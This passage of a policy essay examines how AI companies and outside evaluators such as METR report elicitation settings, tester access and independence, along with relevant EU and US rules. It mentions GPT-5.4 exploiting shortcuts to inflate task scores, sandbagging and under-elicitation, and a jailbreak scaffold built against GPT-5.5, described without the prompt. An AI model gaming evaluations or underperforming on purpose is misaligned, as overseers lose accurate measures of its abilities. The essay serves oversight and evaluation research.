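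Gyges is also concerned about METR's social and financial ties. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the research organisation RAND, to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges can't prove that anyone meant the money to reach METR, and accepts that METR seems to have mostly cut its direct tie to the grant-maker. These ties are reasons to ask for disclosure, but Gyges doesn't identify any finding that changed because of them.

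The hope of future access could have a similar effect, since Staufer and colleagues' interviewees stress that companies give outsiders access voluntarily. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may not be invited back. But this pressure wouldn't always make results more reassuring. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that companies have benefited from somewhat frightening results, which make their models look powerful, and that they can promote such results by choosing who gets access and what to feature in a system card. An evaluator that wants to be invited back might then overstate a model's abilities.

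Time pressure is easier to observe. The interviewees described a conflict between careful testing and companies' wish to release quickly, and several wanted standard timetables. One test of Mythos 5 shows how little a quick evaluation may establish. Before the model's release in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't establish the bound. METR said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. It still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on trends in earlier models and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic.

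A company could measure how these pressures affect scores by giving the same model to several equally skilled teams and varying only their pay, time or right to publish.

### Access against independence

Company staff know how the model was trained, which tests went wrong and which scaffold works best. They can also fine-tune the model and run it with refusals removed. Outsiders usually have less knowledge and access, but their careers don't depend on the model's release. The Frontier Model Forum draws the same contrast and concludes that outside assessments should complement internal work without replacing it.

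A simple model shows how the two advantages trade off:

chance that the public learns of a dangerous ability = chance that testers find it × chance that they report it

Suppose an internal team has a 90% chance of finding a given ability but, under pressure, would report it plainly only half the time. The public then has a 45% chance of learning of it. An outside team with poor access might have a 50% chance of finding the ability and a 90% chance of reporting it if found, which also gives 45%. If both teams test the model and their failures are unrelated, the chance rises to about 70%. Outsiders with an insider's access would reach 81% on their own, but if the company blocked half of their reports, the figure would fall to about 41%, lower than for the outsiders with poor access. These numbers are invented, but they show why a system card needs to disclose whether evaluators had the right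 to publish as well as how much access they had.

The Forum says outsiders should get only the minimum information necessary, to protect training data, model weights and other secrets. This rule is reasonable for weights, which an attacker could steal more easily from a small non-profit than from a large company. The rule is harder to apply to elicitation, because neither side knows in advance which detail will explain a low score. In the dispute over Sonnet 3.6, the useful details would have been time limits, the number of runs and failures in Anthropic's infrastructure.

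Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic said it was embedding evaluators because it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of the information could help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. It also said evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

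Gyges had objected to this plan when Anthropic proposed it in September. One objection was that METR had about 35 employees, few of whom worked directly on evaluations, while Anthropic employed thousands. The other was that Anthropic could end the arrangement whenever it liked, which a bank can't do with its regulator. Both concern METR's power to supervise Anthropic. A small team that Anthropic could dismiss might still find and publish something important, as long as it had the right to publish before it left.

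### What METR learned from Anthropic's private material

Outside reviewers can find errors and add evidence of their own, as METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 show. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Besides its doubts about the staff survey, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests, but wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone.

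Five months later, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version of Anthropic's report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

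The internal version of the report contained examples that the public one left out. The reviewers said these examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though they still agreed that the risk was low. An equally skilled reviewer with only the public report would probably have judged the monitoring to be stronger.

Their reason for agreeing is that the models can't do enough damage, so the conclusion that the risk is low is only as strong as the capability tests behind it. METR's own tests of Mythos 5 in June did not find the limit of what it could do. The conclusion may still be right, but better elicitation could weaken the case for it without any change in the models' behaviour.

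METR's review opens by disclosing that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but redacted nothing. METR made small changes after hearing from Anthropic, but its conclusions stayed the same. It had seen only the internal report, because it began the review before Anthropic offered employee-like access. The two short paragraphs that disclose this contain more information about access and editorial control than most of the reports in *Audit Cards*.

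In November METR published two assessments made with much deeper access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

All three times, METR criticised Anthropic's argument but agreed that the risk was low. A suspicious reader could conclude that METR finds fault only where doing so does the company little harm. But the models may also have been too weak to cause a catastrophe, in which case any competent evaluator would have agreed. The finding about the threshold counts against the suspicion, since Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted to hear that it might have missed its own warning sign.

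Deeper access also gave Anthropic more to withhold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

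METR had used a similar statement in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* said that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers could check most of METR's reasoning in that report, but in the November assessment they have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that, as METR says, often had several plausible interpretations. METR's funding, staff and ties to Anthropic therefore matter more for the November assessment than for the earlier report.

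Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outsiders can judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only a verdict, a company can hire a friendly evaluator and few people will notice. Cotra accepts that this transparency has limits. In its investigation of the July incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

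## Why the details are left out, and what rules and standards now ask for

Companies and evaluators have several reasons for leaving details out of their reports. Most justify withholding details such as a working jailbreak or test answers, but they rarely justify leaving out the token budget or the number of testers.

### Misuse and leaked test questions

A full account of a dangerous-capability test could help someone misuse the model. Canada's AI safety institute recommends openness by default, with exceptions for datasets that contain dangerous answers, lessons from adversarial testing, and test questions that could end up in a model's training data. These recommendations appear in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

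Evaluators can publish substitutes for what they withhold. For example, if they can't release a set of questions about weapons, they can explain how they created and checked it, describe it in general terms, and give a harmless made-up example. The institute also distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can see more under suitable controls, and the developer may need everything, including the weaknesses the testers found.

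OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) includes a good example of such a description. Expert testers at AISI found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had provided. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build a scaffold that inserted the jailbreak and kept it in place from one turn to the next. Readers learn who attacked the model, what software they built and why it helped, but don't see the jailbreak.

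Most elicitation settings are much less sensitive than a jailbreak. An attacker gains little from knowing that testers allowed 50 million tokens, ten attempts and web search, because anyone can raise a token limit and try again. The sensitive parts are more likely to be fine-tuning examples that solve dangerous tasks, or prompts that break a weapons project into steps. A company could withhold those and still report, for example, that it fine-tuned the model on 400 examples written by three virologists.

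If a company thinks even the exact token budget is too revealing, it can give a range. AISI's illustration uses a model whose score rises by about 5.4 percentage points with each doubling of the budget. For that model, a range of 10 to 20 million tokens leaves readers uncertain about the score by about five points. A range of 10 to 100 million leaves them uncertain by about 18 points, which could easily span a safety threshold.

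Contamination is a narrower reason for secrecy. If a developer trains a model on a test's questions, the score no longer shows how the model would handle new ones. The Canadian institute thinks evaluators may have to withhold a large share of their questions, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training data. This is a reason to hide questions and answers, but not details such as the number of attempts allowed, which don't reveal the answers.

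Keeping a test private can also make its scores less informative. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* simulates a market in which AI companies compete for customers who can see benchmark scores. When the simulated evaluator made its benchmarks private, most scores predicted user satisfaction better, but a few predicted it worse. The simulation is highly simplified and meant to suggest hypotheses, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

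### Trade secrets and testers' privacy

Some elicitation methods are commercially valuable. A scaffold that improves a model's performance could become a product, as Codex and Claude Code did, and a competitor could copy a good fine-tuning dataset. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's November assessment for a similar reason.

A company can keep its scaffold private by running the test again with a public one and reporting both scores. If it reports 47% with the public scaffold and 58% with its own, competitors learn that the private scaffold is better but not how it works, and readers learn how much the choice of scaffold affects the score. OpenAI already does something similar by encouraging outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex. Codex has an open-source command-line version, so naming it reveals no private details.

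An outside evaluator could also read the private material and vouch for it. A specific statement would be most useful, such as METR's proposed declaration that the testers know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Readers would then need to know about the evaluator's funding and ties, as with METR's November assessment.

OpenAI also gives evaluators guidance on how to get the best performance from its models. This probably raises scores, which is good in a test of dangerous abilities. But an evaluator that uses the guidance depends partly on the developer for its method, and should disclose this in its report. It could also report the score it reached before using the guidance.

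Privacy is a good reason to leave out testers' names. An expert on biological weapons could be targeted for harassment or recruitment, and contractors' employers may not want publicity. Companies can still describe the group as a whole, as Staufer and colleagues suggest. In a very small group, exact details could identify someone, so a company might say "more than five years' experience" instead of giving a job history.

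### Cost, haste and the lack of a standard

Testing under several budgets costs money, and a company that wants to release a model next week may not have time for it. This can explain why a card gives a single score where a curve would be better, but not why it leaves out the budget used for that score, since the testers must already have chosen a limit or accepted a default.

Effort is a better excuse for leaving out details when there are hundreds of small decisions to document. Elicitation produces many intermediate results, and different teams may keep their records in different places. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends saving the model version, the code version and all relevant settings with the logs of each run. The network brings together government bodies from ten members,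 including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. A team that followed this recommendation could fill in much of a report from its logs.

The network acknowledges that third-party evaluators often have little money, but it does not say which practices they should prioritize. Reporting settings is a strong candidate because it costs much less than adding runs or human graders.

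Until recently, companies could also say that nobody had told them what to report. *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of academic papers, supports this explanation. Among papers whose full text they could read, 71.9% described the prompting strategy, but only 5.6% of those on models that can use tools said whether the model had access to tools. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.18%) disclosed every setting that applied to their model. That share rose from 0.60% in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026, so reporting habits seem to be changing, though very slowly.

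Medicine has several established guidelines for reporting AI studies, and 28% of medical papers gave the date of the test, compared with 5% of coding papers. But only 1.28% of medical papers disclosed every applicable setting, compared with 2.42% of coding papers. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that the main medical guidelines don't cover settings such as reasoning mode and scaffold. Researchers may report little beyond what guidelines or local custom require, though the two fields differ in many other ways.

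This excuse is weaker now that standards such as STREAM (2025) exist. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compares its reporting system with 15 earlier schemes and tools, many of them for documenting models, data or tests. It notes that documentation that requires filling in new forms has not been widely adopted, so its system collects as much as it can automatically from existing records.

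### Whether companies leave out details to keep scores low

Ho and Berg note that companies have a reason to test too little, since finding a dangerous ability means extra work. A company that tested too little would also have a reason not to publish the settings that would reveal this. Such a company would be likely to leave elicitation out of its cards, but so would one that was merely careless.

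*Frontier Lag* helps to separate the two causes because it covers academic papers, and academics don't have to add safeguards when a model scores well. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode disclosed whether it was on, and the rate in abstracts was 2.2%. These low rates suggest that the wish for a low score isn't the main cause of missing details, since academics would then be expected to report far more than companies do.

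An omission reveals little about a company's motive. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company wants to hide weak testing, and that such a company would always leave out the setting. If a company without that motive would leave the setting out 79% of the time, as the academics did, an omission should raise the reader's estimate only to about 56%.

Academics could have had their own reasons to want low scores, for example if they hoped to show that AI fails at their profession's work. Gringras and Salahshoor checked for one sign of this by measuring how far each paper's model was behind the best one available, using an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points. It was only 0.29 points smaller for papers with negative conclusions than for papers with positive ones, a difference that could easily be chance. So researchers who found that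 AI failed don't seem to have chosen unusually weak models.

The comparison with companies is still rough. A system card can run to hundreds of pages, while a journal article has a length limit, and a company's staff know far more about their model's settings than most academics do, so one might reasonably expect companies to do better than 21.2%. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't test why authors left details out.

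For *Evaluation Cards*, which has figures for companies, Reuel and colleagues gathered about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. They checked whether each result came with the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum number of tokens, and for agents, also the test's plan and limits. At least one of these details was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The maximum number of tokens was missing for 95.6%, and no result for an agent included the test's plan or limits.

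In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers gave none of the basic settings, while the outsiders gave 16.6% of them on average. A wish for low scores is unlikely to explain the developers' omissions, because they also left the settings out for the many ordinary benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and coding, where they want high scores for their marketing.

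The gap may also come partly from how the results reached the database. Some results came directly from testing software, which records settings automatically, and outsiders may have used such software more often. The missing settings make disagreements hard to resolve. Where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases.

Scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on how much they disclose about their models, also suggest poor disclosure. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a report that the average score fell from 58 to 40 over the past two releases. The index covers much more than testing, and its average can fall because companies disclose less or because the index becomes stricter.

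Carelessness and habit explain much of what is missing, and would probably produce today's system cards even if no company wanted a low score. But a company that did want one could leave out the same details without standing out. Researchers could look for this by comparing tests within one card. If a company regularly gave token budgets for coding benchmarks but not for biology tests, the wish for a low score would be a more plausible explanation, because a token budget reveals nothing dangerous.

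### What the law requires in Europe

The European Union has detailed rules on elicitation. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, and they can show they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises the risk of under-elicitation and sandbagging. When misuse is the concern, testers must match what realistic attackers could get from the model. The scaffold and tools should match how people are expected to use the model.

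This comes close to asking for the highest score an attacker could get. The Code doesn't set a number of tokens or attempts, which would soon be out of date. But people can disagree about what counts as "state of the art", as the dispute over Anthropic's RE-Bench score shows.

The Code also requires tests by independent external evaluators, with two exemptions. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can skip these tests if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The second exemption depends partly on comparable benchmark performance. Poor elicitation could therefore make a new model look no more capable than the compliant one, and let the company avoid the outside testing that might have found the mistake.

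Companies that follow the Code must send a Safety and Security Model Report to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The public has no right to the full report. Companies must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive material from it. European officials may therefore learn how a company elicited its model's capabilities even when the public sees only the system card.

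The Code is optional, and a company can comply with the AI Act in other ways. The rules for new general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to a model or order a recall began a year later. Regulators have therefore been able to demand missing details for only a few months.

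### What the law requires in California and New York

California's law makes more information public but requires less detail. The bill became law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires companies to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can satisfy these requirements.

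The law doesn't require a company to use outside evaluators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) refers to the "involvement of third-party evaluators (if any)". The law also doesn't list what a company must disclose about them, such as their expertise, pay or access to the model.

Companies can redact parts of the required documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons, but they have to describe what kind of material they removed and why. This rule would help readers of every system card, but it applies only to information the law requires. The law doesn't require companies to report the token budget, for example, so they can leave it out without explaining why.

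An earlier draft of California's SB 53 included annual third-party audits of whether companies followed their own safety protocols. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed these audits in mid-2025, with a 2030 start to give the young auditing industry time to grow. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the final law for having no strong requirement for third-party verification. The group expects that without one, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly extreme cases.

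New York's RAISE Act originally had a stronger rule on testing. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. This would have covered elicitation, though developers would only have had to keep the details, not publish them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

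### What companies promise about their own elicitation

California's law relies heavily on the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves. A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies a reason to make vague promises such as "appropriate elicitation", which they probably can't break, instead of specific ones such as testing with at least 50 million tokens.

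*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the non-profit SaferAI, gives an idea of how much companies have promised. It rates 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. One of these is whether the company justifies its elicitation as strong enough to match the efforts of potential attackers. For full marks, a framework should also give details such as how much computing the company uses for fine-tuning. The scores were:

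| Company | Justification of elicitation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 | 50% |
| Amazon | 25% |
| xAI, Nvidia, Magic, Naver, Cohere | 0% |

OpenAI did well because it carefully described several elicitation strategies. Anthropic and Microsoft recognised the need to match realistic attackers and listed some methods, but gave no quantities. The companies did better on elicitation than on their frameworks as a whole, where the median score was 18%.

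These ratings cover what companies promise, and a company may do more or less than that. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gave details of elicitation for only some of its tests, even though the company scored 90%. A company that scored zero may still test well, but outsiders have no written commitment to hold it to. The audits in California's earlier draft would have had the same problem, since an auditor can't check whether a company followed a rule that isn't in its protocol.

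The ratings for outside testing were lower. No company scored above 25% for having third parties vet its evaluation methods. All 12 scored zero on whether they promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

### What the voluntary standards cover

Several organisations published guidance on reporting in 2026. OpenAI released its playbook on 29 May. The international network completed its document around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes, and Canada's guidance belongs to a series of posts by members of the network. The table shows which details each one tells evaluators to record or report:

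| Detail | OpenAI | International network | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Elicitation** | | | |
| Prompts | Yes, as part of the scaffold | Yes, including each change | Yes |
| Tools and scaffold | Yes | Leaves these to other guides | In general terms |
| Limits on tokens, time or cost | Yes | Reasoning effort only | Not named |
| Number of attempts | Yes | Yes, and how to combine the scores | As part of the intended use |
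| Safeguards on or off | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Settings tried and rejected | Not named | Yes | Not named |
| **Testers** | | | |
| Ties to the developer | Not named | Not named | Yes |
| Number and expertise | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Time, access and pay | Effort allowed, for tests of safeguards | Not named | Not named |

OpenAI's list is the strongest on elicitation. It includes the number of turns, tokens and attempts, the time taken, the cost and, where it applies, the expected cost per success. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, evaluators should describe the result as a lower bound.

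OpenAI also recommends that a report specify what kind of claim it supports. To estimate the most a model can do, testers should use the strongest setup that a capable user could plausibly have. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same for both. The CORE-Bench results for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 show that the two approaches can rank the same models differently.

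Another item is how the testers dealt with cheating. When METR tested GPT-5.4, its first calculation gave a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some successful runs, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting those runs. A report that gave only one of these numbers would leave out a judgement that changes the result by about a factor of two.

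The playbook's list of details is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and it includes no rule for explaining what an evaluator left out. The playbook is also written for third parties, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's own system cards.

The international network gives the most practical advice on elicitation. It advises testers to divide a benchmark into three separate parts, one more than in METR's procedure: two to five questions for exploring the model's behaviour, about 70–80% of the questions for improving prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

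Holding so few questions back for the final score makes it less precise. If a model gets 60% on a test of 100 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.10

With only 25 questions left for the final score, it grows to about 19 points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark doesn't need to give up as large a share of its data. But a report should include both the number of questions used for the final score and the number in the whole benchmark.

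The network's document covers automated tests of models and leaves out red-teaming, expert assessments and uplift trials, where the choice of people matters most. It also refers readers elsewhere for most questions about agents. The guides it recommends include NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance from the US standards agency, which discusses matters such as scaffold design in more depth. NIST calls elicitation "performance optimisation", so people who search the draft for "elicitation", the more common term, may miss the relevant part.

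All three documents in the table are much weaker on testers than on elicitation. Canada's guidance tells evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and any interest they have in the result, but not how many people took part or what they knew. The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions cover access, pay and conflicts of interest, but they are conditions for doing independent work, not for reporting it, so an evaluator could meet them all and publish a report that never mentions them.

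A company could cover most of both halves of the table in a short paragraph, such as this invented one: "Twelve biologists with doctorates but no weapons training each worked for 16 hours on a version of the model that did not refuse requests. We paid them by the hour, and two had worked for us before. The model had web search and our private scaffold, with up to 20 million tokens and ten attempts per task. We have withheld the prompts because they could help an attacker, but an outside evaluator read them and could not easily improve the score." The example contains no names, dangerous instructions or test questions, and it doesn't explain how the private scaffold works.
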